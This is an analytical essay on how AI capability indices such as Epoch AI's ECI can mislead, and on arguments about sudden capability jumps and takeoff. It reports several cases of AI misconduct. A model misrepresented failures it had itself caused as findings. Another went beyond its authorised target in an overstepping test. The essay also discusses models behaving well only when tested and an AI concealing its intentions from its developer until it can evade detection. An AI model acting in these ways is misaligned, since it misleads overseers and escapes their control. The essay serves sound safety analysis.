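Every chart of the frontier plots models by release date, which can change without any change in research. If a developer cuts its usual testing period before release from six months to two, its next model arrives four months early and appears four months ahead of the trend. Later models keep that lead, so the series looks exactly as it would after a level jump. A developer that lengthens its testing from two months to six could hide a real jump of the same size.

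The number of releases also matters, because a frontier trend uses only record-setting models, and a record partly reflects luck. If scores have independent errors of about 2 points, the top score among two equally capable models will be 1.1 points too high on average, and the top score among ten will be 3.1 points too high. Increasing the number of models from two to ten can therefore raise the record by 2 points, or seven weeks of progress, even if none of the models is more capable.

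Epoch AI filled in daily values between records, which stops a burst of small releases from carrying extra weight. This method can't correct for lucky scores or for a change in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it.

### What a perfect score is worth

Perfect scores are a particular problem for the ECI because, on an S-curve, an expected score of exactly 100% would require infinite capability. This had little effect on the least-squares fit of 2025. If the fit predicted 97% and the model scored 100%, the squared error was less than a tenth of the error from missing a middling score by 10 percentage points. Raising the model's estimated capability further would have improved the fit very little.

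The Bayesian fit is more sensitive to Epoch AI's choice to record perfect scores as 99.9%, because its assumed noise is smaller near the maximum. On a benchmark where predictions typically miss middling scores by 10 points, predicting 97% for a perfect score counts against the fit about as much as a 10-point miss in the middle.

On a short benchmark, recording a perfect score as 99.9% implies a higher ability than the data can support. Suppose a test has 30 questions and a slope of 0.1. A model that gets 29 right scores 96.7%, and that score alone places it 34 points above the benchmark's difficulty. One more correct answer would give it a perfect score, recorded as 99.9%, which places it 69 points above. Yet a model that answers 97.7% of such questions correctly in the long run, which corresponds to 37 points, would get all 30 right about half the time.

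A model's other results keep its ECI from moving nearly that far, and the fit can also adjust the benchmark's slope or noise. But Tim H found that the cut-off still affects the index. The strongest models have the largest number of perfect scores, so the choice of cut-off matters most at the frontier, where people look for jumps. In the November fit, Claude Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Recalculating that gap with perfect scores recorded as 99% or 99.5% would show how much of it depends on the cut-off.

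## What does one number leave out?

The ECI would still give each model only one number even if its scale were flawless. Its formula implies that a model with a higher number has a higher expected score on every benchmark, from mathematics to image reading, but real models often don't fit this pattern. The index also omits anything its benchmarks don't measure, such as what an answer costs or how often a model states a guess as fact.

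### Uneven abilities

GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering on versions of the index that each cover one field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these versions take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. A mathematics score of 170 therefore means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 170. The six-point gap between its two scores equals about five months of progress at the frontier pace.

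These scores compare Astra with other language models, so Astra isn't necessarily better at mathematics than at software engineering in any absolute sense. The scores also can't show which field is improving fastest. Suppose the best models gain 10 points on the general index while their scores on a mathematics benchmark rise from 20% to 80%. The fit then gives the benchmark a slope of about 0.28. If the scores had risen only from 33% to 67%, the slope would be about 0.14. Converting the scores back to capability gives a gain of 10 points in both cases, so every field seems to improve at the general pace. A one-off jump by a single model still shows up, because the slope is fitted to the results of many models.

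A developer's models can keep the same strengths for several generations. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than expected from their general scores. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

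Other combined scores hide similar differences. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, but called it "bad at software engineering". They also deliberately left out government and real estate to track the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, so the ranking is of little use for judging how well models do an estate agent's work.

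People fit on a single scale even less well than models do. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. The formula would predict higher scores on both tests for whichever group the index rated higher.

In August 2026, researchers extended the index by giving every test-taker four abilities instead of one:

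expected score = guessing score + (1 − guessing score) × σ(Σ weightₖ × abilityₖ − difficulty)

Each benchmark has its own four weights, which set how much each ability counts. The researchers also entered groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. This version predicted withheld scores much better than a version with one ability. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

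| Ability | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Long tasks as an agent | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the best models |

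The models' lead in science comes partly from recall. On one chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but that gap probably reflects how much of the field a model can recall more than how well it would do research. The result for puzzles is uncertain and may already be out of date. In four of the ten runs of the fit, the best models came out below the average person, but days later OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series.

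### A jump in one field

A model can jump in one field with hardly any effect on its overall score. Suppose that 3 of 59 equally weighted benchmarks cover a field, and a new model gains 20 points in that field alone. Its overall score rises by about one point, which is less than a month of progress.

Hacking has even less weight because the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to build a separate cyber index. The current version adds 34 benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on the first version, in June 2026, while outsiders' estimates of its general score were roughly on trend.

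Even an index for one field combines different skills. Epoch AI distinguished between finding unknown flaws in software and exploiting known ones. The cyber index mostly measures exploitation, at which Mythos Preview had clearly improved a great deal. Every available benchmark for finding unknown flaws was saturated, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

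That apparent jump may partly reflect more searching, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations checking their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. It may have been more useful in practice because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

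Part of the public argument came from a mix-up over versions. Some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and found the two about equally good. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, but several of the tests used at first were too easy to show the difference.

Later scores look more like a one-time jump than a lasting change of pace. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave Mythos Preview a cyber score of 165 and GPT-6 Astra, released five months after it, a score of 171. That six-point gain is close to the frontier pace on the general index. But some cyber scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of a couple of points could easily be noise.

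### Wrong answers and missing answers

On a benchmark that measures the percentage of correct answers, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Guessing can raise the score, since some guesses are right. But a confident mistake is usually much worse than "I don't know" for a user who cannot check the answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this difference with a set of factual questions:

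hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor. The model's accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement came from answering "I don't know" more often. In November, the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is tied for first on the ECI. In October, it reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was three points below GPT-6 Astra on that month's ECI.

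Suppose that two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a hallucination rate of 59% and the other with a rate of 4%:

| Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 60 | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| 4% | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |

The models have the same accuracy, so an index built from accuracy would give them the same score. But more than a quarter of the answers the first model gives will mislead someone who relies on it.

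### From test scores to finished work

Benchmark tasks tend to be well defined and easy to mark, but a lot of paid work is neither. Epoch AI tried to measure the difference by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. The criteria they missed were often the hard ones, so this score doesn't mean that the models had done 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important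 finding about those models' abilities. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the trial if a person had submitted it.

Automation has a threshold effect because a company saves little while somebody still has to find and fix a model's mistakes, but can hand the task over once the work is good enough to use as it is. This has already happened with one task at Epoch AI, which dropped a simple chart-making exercise from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

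In November, Hong tested six models on tasks of this kind, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of any models. None of the six met the standard for employees. Epoch AI is a small research organisation with particular standards, so other employers might be less demanding.

Models have had more trouble with open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and the models may do better or worse at matching others.

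Two models with equal scores can also differ in price. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra cost $7.09 per task, about 40% less than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 led a later version of the index, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026). A wait that long may be fine for checking software overnight, but not for a conversation.

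A higher score on a single measure may hardly matter for everyday use. Fable 5.2 scored at least five points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the ECI, equal to about four months of progress. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought it would not be appreciably better at most things people use AI for, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. The score and his judgement are consistent if Opus 5.5 can already do nearly everything most people ask of it.

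An index can also miss improvements in speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. An index of scores would include the 6.9-point gain but not the time saved, and an office might well value the time more.

Results also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and to any tools it can use. EconoTimes (2026) describes two official ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the developer's own system. Depending on which result they saw, readers who saw only one would conclude either that the test was still hard for Astra or that Astra had saturated it. A user's own software may differ from both of these setups.

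Measured productivity can contradict both test scores and people's impressions. In a 2025 experiment, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This is weak evidence about current models, because the programmers used tools from early 2025. METR later struggled to repeat the experiment, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests the tools had become more useful, but it also makes the size of the benefit harder to measure.

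### What a model tends to do

A model's *disposition* is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A capability test can show that a model has the skill to break into a computer, but not whether it would do so without permission when it gets stuck on some other task.

OpenAI built a test of this kind after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. In Lee's fit of the ECI, Sol scored 162 and Astra 166, a difference of three and a half months of progress. Nobody could have guessed from those scores how differently the two models would behave on the test.

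A rate of 0% in a test does not mean that the model never oversteps. If a model oversteps in 3% of cases, the probability of seeing no violation in 100 attempts is

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%

Ruling out rare behaviour takes far more attempts than ranking two models by skill. A model with no violations in 100 attempts could still plausibly have a true violation rate of almost 3%. At that rate, it would commit about 30,000 violations in a million similar tasks.

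Dispositions are also harder to test than abilities because a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, whereas solving a problem demonstrates ability even if the model recognises the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this possibility and covers alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, in a separate chapter from dangerous capabilities. A high capability score doesn't show whether a model is safe without evidence about its alignment, because skill makes a well-behaved model more useful and a badly behaved one more dangerous.

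### Thresholds in safety rules

Developers' safety frameworks define when a model needs extra precautions, usually by setting a threshold for each dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the Chinese news report by 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*.

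A limit on the overall score would often apply at the wrong time. Mythos Preview needed precautions against hacking when its general capability was roughly on trend. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field, so such a model could stay below the limit. A system trained only for biology might be dangerous at a score where a chatbot would be harmless. Different risks also need different precautions. Vetting customers may reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it doesn't stop a model from weakening its developer's security while doing research for the developer.

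Separate thresholds have their own weakness. Somebody has to think of each danger and design a test for it first, so an unexpected ability has no threshold.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the amount of computation in training as a first filter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model in detail and reducing the risks. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

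Compute has one great advantage over any test score, including the ECI. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately doing badly in a test. But the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. At the sixfold yearly saving from better software that Epoch AI estimates, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need

10²⁵ ÷ 6² = 2.8 × 10²³

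operations in 2026, far below the threshold. A regulator who wanted to keep catching the same capability would have to lower the threshold every year, and would then have to deal with many more models, most of them probably harmless. An ability threshold doesn't drift in this way, but applying it requires somebody to test the model.

### Why not use several numbers?

Epoch AI doesn't propose using the ECI alone, and publishes it alongside scores for separate fields, the warning about specialised models and the trial of real work. Someone choosing a model to write software should look at the software score. But using several numbers to follow AI as a whole over several years creates problems that a single number avoids.

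Estimating several abilities takes more data than anyone has. The researchers who fitted four abilities had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. The average test-taker had about six scores, which is not much to estimate four abilities from. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as other people at everything, and that a new model in a series is probably better than the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second makes the results more likely to show steady progress, which is a problem for anyone using them to look for a jump.

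The OECD avoids statistical fitting by having experts describe five levels of performance on each of nine scales, including language, creativity and the handling of objects. The descriptions are easier to understand than an ECI score and cover abilities that the ECI barely measures. But they are still a trial version, and the experts found no comprehensive benchmark for creativity. The rating for social interaction used ChatGPT 4o, which is now several generations old. With only five levels, a model could improve for a long time without moving up a level.

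Measuring models on several scales often gives no overall ranking. If strength in one ability were unrelated to strength in the others, the probability that one of two models led on all four abilities would be 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. Strengths tend to go together, so the real figure is higher, but split results are common among the best models. Deciding which model is ahead overall then requires weighting the abilities, which combines them into a single number again.

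Jumps become harder to recognise too. Suppose that a forecaster follows ten fields, and that an ordinary new model has a 5% chance of landing above the expected band in each one. If the fields are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

To bring the chance of a false alarm back to 5%, the forecaster would have to widen each band by more than half, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. On the general index in April 2026, a model had to be about four months ahead of the trend to land above the band. With ten similar bands, each widened by this much, it would have to be more than six months ahead in some field. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in hacking would only just have landed above its band.

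## Are there reasons to expect a sudden jump?

The frontier trend has had only one clear break, in 2024, and one break is too few to estimate how often AI capability jumps. People who expect a sudden jump and people who doubt one therefore draw on the history of other technologies and on arguments about how AI systems improve. They also disagree about whether a steady rise in capability would have steady effects.

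### How often other technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends, such as ship size and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The group collected examples of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, chose measures for each and looked for historical data. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

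They counted jumps equal to more than ten years of progress and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|
| More than ten years | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Large | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Large and robust | 12 of 38 (32%) |

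*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the last row. One is the building of the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt. The height of the world's tallest structure had taken about 7,000 years to rise from 5 metres to 13, and the pyramid raised it to 62.5.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic modern case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 with development costs included, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. These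 estimates are rough, but they show that an invention can be an enormous jump on one measure without being a visible jump on another.

Some jumps came from a steady trend that the record did not show. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. It could not cross an ocean, so aeroplanes did not count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic. They kept getting faster, and when one had the range for a non-stop crossing, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump, from aeroplanes to intercontinental missiles, by watching the speed of rockets. Similarly, a new AI approach that improves quickly from a low level doesn't appear in a frontier trend until it sets a record.

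### What selection does to the base rate

AI Impacts chose technologies that somebody already suspected had jumped, so its figure of 32% is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Reading mostly Wikipedia articles, he judged that 12 of them had made a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of 50, or roughly 10%. For a technology that does jump, he put the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1%. Combined with the 10%, that gives 0.1% a year for technologies overall.

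The guess of a third has a little support. AI Impacts had also studied seven of the technologies in which Sempere saw a big jump, or a plausible one, and confirmed a jump in three. For AI, he raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a chance of perhaps 2% a year if one happens at all. He did not derive these figures from a model.

This is weak evidence about the jumps people argue over in AI, which are far smaller. The frontier advances by 14 ECI points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points. The 2024 jump in level was worth about nine months of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it. Its study included the ratings of chess programs, which never jumped by ten years between 1984 and 2018 but were about four years ahead of trend in 2008. A four-year jump on the ECI would be by far the largest on record.

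The study is more useful for judging what tends to follow a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The 2024 break in AI scores fits this pattern, since the level and the slope rose together. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason to treat a jump in level as a warning that progress may speed up.

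### The case for steady progress

Christiano argues for continuity in two steps. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI system is easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. That version would be nearly as useful, so it would change the world a great deal before the better one arrived.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception he concedes. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that such bombs were already worth building by the time physicists discovered they were possible, so governments never spent small sums on weaker ones first. AI is different because companies have sold weaker systems for years. *Foom and doom 1*, a defence of the sudden view, accepts that breakthroughs which could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, though it gives counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

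Heavy spending on AI also leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending. When the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, a reader commenting on Sempere's article considered a secret government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would have cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much, but training compute was growing so fast that the project would have been less than four years ahead of the trend.

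The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument from the history of innovation in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, on Overcoming Bias. He points out that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small advances, so a team could leap far ahead of its rivals only if AI progress came in unusually large lumps. In a response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes intelligence as an ability averaged over many mental tasks. On that view, a big leap in intelligence would need improvements in a great many tasks at once.

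Hanson proposed using citations to test whether a field advances in unusually large lumps. Larger advances attract more citations, so such a field should have an unusually uneven distribution of citations. In most fields, the distributions look almost identical once citation counts are divided by the field's average, and Hanson expected machine learning to be no different. He noted that citations might instead reflect how an advance ranks within its field, which would weaken the test because every field has a top-ranked paper.

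The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that progress comes in lumps. This successor to AlphaGo learned Go without any human games and soon surpassed all that people had learned about the game. Hanson replied that one big lump, like one big earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

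### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for discontinuity compares humans with chimpanzees. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed why humans can build nuclear power plants when chimpanzees, with very similar brains, can't build a tenth of one. Natural selection favoured abilities like making hand axes and outwitting other people, but the resulting brain was general enough for physics and metallurgy as well. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can make a huge range of abilities possible, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

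Christiano replies that evolution did not select for scientific ability. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at science for that reason, and the ability could appear abruptly as a side effect of selection for something else. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on making models useful, and a quantity that people work on directly tends to improve steadily.

AI Impacts' data give this reply some support. Sixteen of its trends measured a feature of a product that was not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and these averaged 0.3 jumps, none of them large. The groups are small and the classification is loose, but the difference is in the direction Christiano's argument implies.

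Yudkowsky does not think the reply answers his point. He argues that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a small change with enormous consequences, so such changes exist. He also rejects the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact, and asks which earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its value.

Both can be partly right. Christiano's argument applies best to the abilities developers optimise for, which are those measured by the benchmarks in an index and those customers pay for. It applies much less to abilities nobody is aiming for, such as deceiving the people who test a model. These could appear as side effects, as the ability to do science did in humans, while the index stays on its trend.

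*Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that even Christiano's continuous scenario is much faster than any mainstream view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano also gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so his forecast differs from Yudkowsky's less than his arguments do.

### When AI does AI research

An AI system that is good at AI research could help to build a better one, which would be better still at research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares this loop to a nuclear reactor. The key number in a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, k would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, a single improvement eventually produces

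total improvement = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 2 units at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At k = 1 or above, it grows without limit, so a small rise in k can turn a loop that fades into one that keeps growing.

The length of each round also matters. In the first reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Some neutrons appear after a delay. If all of them had appeared immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Training a new model can take months, and a delay like that would slow the AI loop.

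Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1. He argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to make each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors, so returns did not diminish sharply. Humans have also never been able to use their inventions to redesign their own brains, as an AI could redesign its software. But fossil evidence can't provide a value of k for a modern AI laboratory, where research depends on scarce computing power as well as ideas.

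Economists would write the speed of research as

research speed = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The exponents come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46, because many of the extra ideas can't be tested until a computer is free.

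Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Improvements also get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| Doubling | 1.3 times as much research each time, computing power fixed | 1.6 times as much, computing power fixed | 1.6 times as much, computing power also doubles |
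|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Third | 9.5 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 8.4 | 15.7 | 6.1 |
| Fifth | 7.5 | 17.1 | 4.9 |

With fixed computing power, the loop speeds up if each doubling takes less than 1.46 times as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more. In the second column, scarce computing power limits the loop even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. In the last column, extra computing power removes that limit, but the laboratory would soon have to double its supply every five months, and chip factories take years to build.

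Even where the loop accelerates, no single step in this table looks like a level jump. The first column would curve upwards on a chart.

### Estimates of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort had to grow to sustain that improvement. They found that software had probably improved faster. In their model, this means that fully automated research would keep accelerating even without more chips, at least for a while. In the table's terms, this suggests that each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, which would be enough for acceleration if labour were the only input. If computing power matters as much as Redwood Research thinks, each doubling would have to take less than 1.46 times as much research as the last, and the evidence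 for that is much less decisive. The historical figures may also overstate what researchers could achieve without more computing power, because laboratories were adding it during those years.

Long before full automation, AI can speed up the people who do the research. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

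If AI made researchers as productive as if they worked four times as fast, research would go 2.15 times as fast and AI progress 1.75 times as fast. The second figure is sensitive to the exponent on labour, and would be 1.3 or 2.1 with the other values that Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible, 0.3 and 0.7. Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain of about 5.3 times, far below the roughly 40 times implied by Anthropic's estimate.

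When Mythos Preview came out, Redwood Research estimated that the real productivity gain at Anthropic was only about 1.55 times. By Redwood's formula, productivity would have to rise about 4.2 times to produce the speed-up of about 1.8 times implied by METR's later findings. Either productivity rose a great deal within months, or AI was helping with things the formula treats as fixed.

One such way is to waste less computing power. If AI chose experiments so well that a laboratory learned as much from half the computing power, the effect would be like doubling the laboratory's computing power for experiments, and research would go about 1.37 times as fast.

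Gains of this kind would weaken the argument that scarce computing power must slow the loop. But they depend on research skill, and in Owen and Bye's test, models fell far short of matching a published training technique. The gains are also limited because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. That would be a change in slope rather than a jump, but it could be just as disruptive. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. In an earlier model by Davidson, AI goes from 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years without any break in the curve.

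### The last step of a job

A smooth rise in capability can also have sudden effects because of how work is organised. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described production processes in which one bad step ruins the whole product. He called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form,

value of the product = full value × quality of step 1 × quality of step 2 × …

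An improvement in one step is therefore worth more when the other steps are already good. The same multiplication makes long tasks hard for a single model, but here it affects which steps a company hands over and what it gains from each.

Suppose a company has a job with ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour. A person gets each step right 99% of the time, and so does the AI on steps it has mastered. On the other steps, the AI succeeds 30% of the time. The company can give the AI the whole job, or keep a person for the steps the AI has not mastered.

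| Steps mastered by the AI | Success if the AI does the whole job | Person's time if a person does the rest | Jobs per person in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0% | 10 hours | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5 hours | 8 |
| 8 | 8% | 2 hours | 20 |
| 9 | 27% | 1 hour | 40 |
| 10 | 90% | none | no limit from staff |

If a company wants the AI to work unsupervised, mastering the ninth step raises the AI's success rate on the whole task by 19 percentage points, and mastering the tenth raises it by another 63. The second gain is more than three times the first, although a benchmark of the ten steps would show two equal gains. If a person does the remaining steps, mastering the ninth doubles output. Once the AI masters the tenth, output depends on how much computing power the company can buy.

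This is a problem for the second step of Christiano's argument, since an AI that does 90% of such a job alone is worth much less than one that does all of it. But the table also shows why he may be right about the economy. A company that keeps one person on the final step already produces ten times as much per person as before, so the world would have changed a good deal before AI could do the whole job. Companies can also check the AI's work or have it try again, which makes a weak step matter less.

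Jobs become fully automated at different times, so the effects would probably be spread out. They would be more sudden if the last step that people still did was the same in many jobs. For example, if people stay involved in thousands of jobs mainly to catch mistakes, a model that reliably detected its own mistakes could fully automate all those jobs at about the same time.

AI research may itself be a job of this kind. As long as people choose the experiments, their working hours limit the pace of research, however quickly AI writes the code. Once AI can do every step well, improving the software also increases the number of researchers, as in the table of doublings. The ability to choose experiments is therefore a better early sign of a sudden jump than a few more points on a coding test.

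### Slightly better than a rival

In a competition, a small absolute gain can greatly change the outcome, because the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides. Suppose one trading program beats another in 55% of trades. That is a slight advantage in a single trade, but the better program comes out ahead about 84% of the time over 101 trades and about 99.9% of the time over 1,001. If customers move their money to whichever program did better over the year, nearly all of it goes to a program that is only slightly better.

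Computer security can have an even sharper threshold, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Imagine software with 1,000 flaws, spread evenly in difficulty from 100 to 200 on a capability scale. A model finds every flaw up to its own level. The defenders have used a model at 160 and repaired everything that it found:

| Attacker's model | Unrepaired flaws it finds |
|---|---|
| 158 | 0 |
| 160 | 0 |
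| 162 | 20 |
| 164 | 40 |

Between 160 and 162, the attacker goes from finding no way into this software to finding 20. At the frontier pace, those two points take about seven weeks of ordinary progress. Its earlier gains, from 100 to 160, had no effect on this software.

The threshold depends on the defence. If the defenders get the better model seven weeks before the attackers and repair the flaws in that time, the attackers again find nothing. The same model can therefore cause a wave of break-ins or none, depending on who gets it first and how quickly the defenders install repairs.

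Yudkowsky gives a more worrying example, in which the opponent is the AI's own developer. An AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant might do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught. Once it could hide everything, it would no longer have that reason to wait. Its ability to conceal might have improved smoothly, but its behaviour would change when the developer could no longer detect the change.
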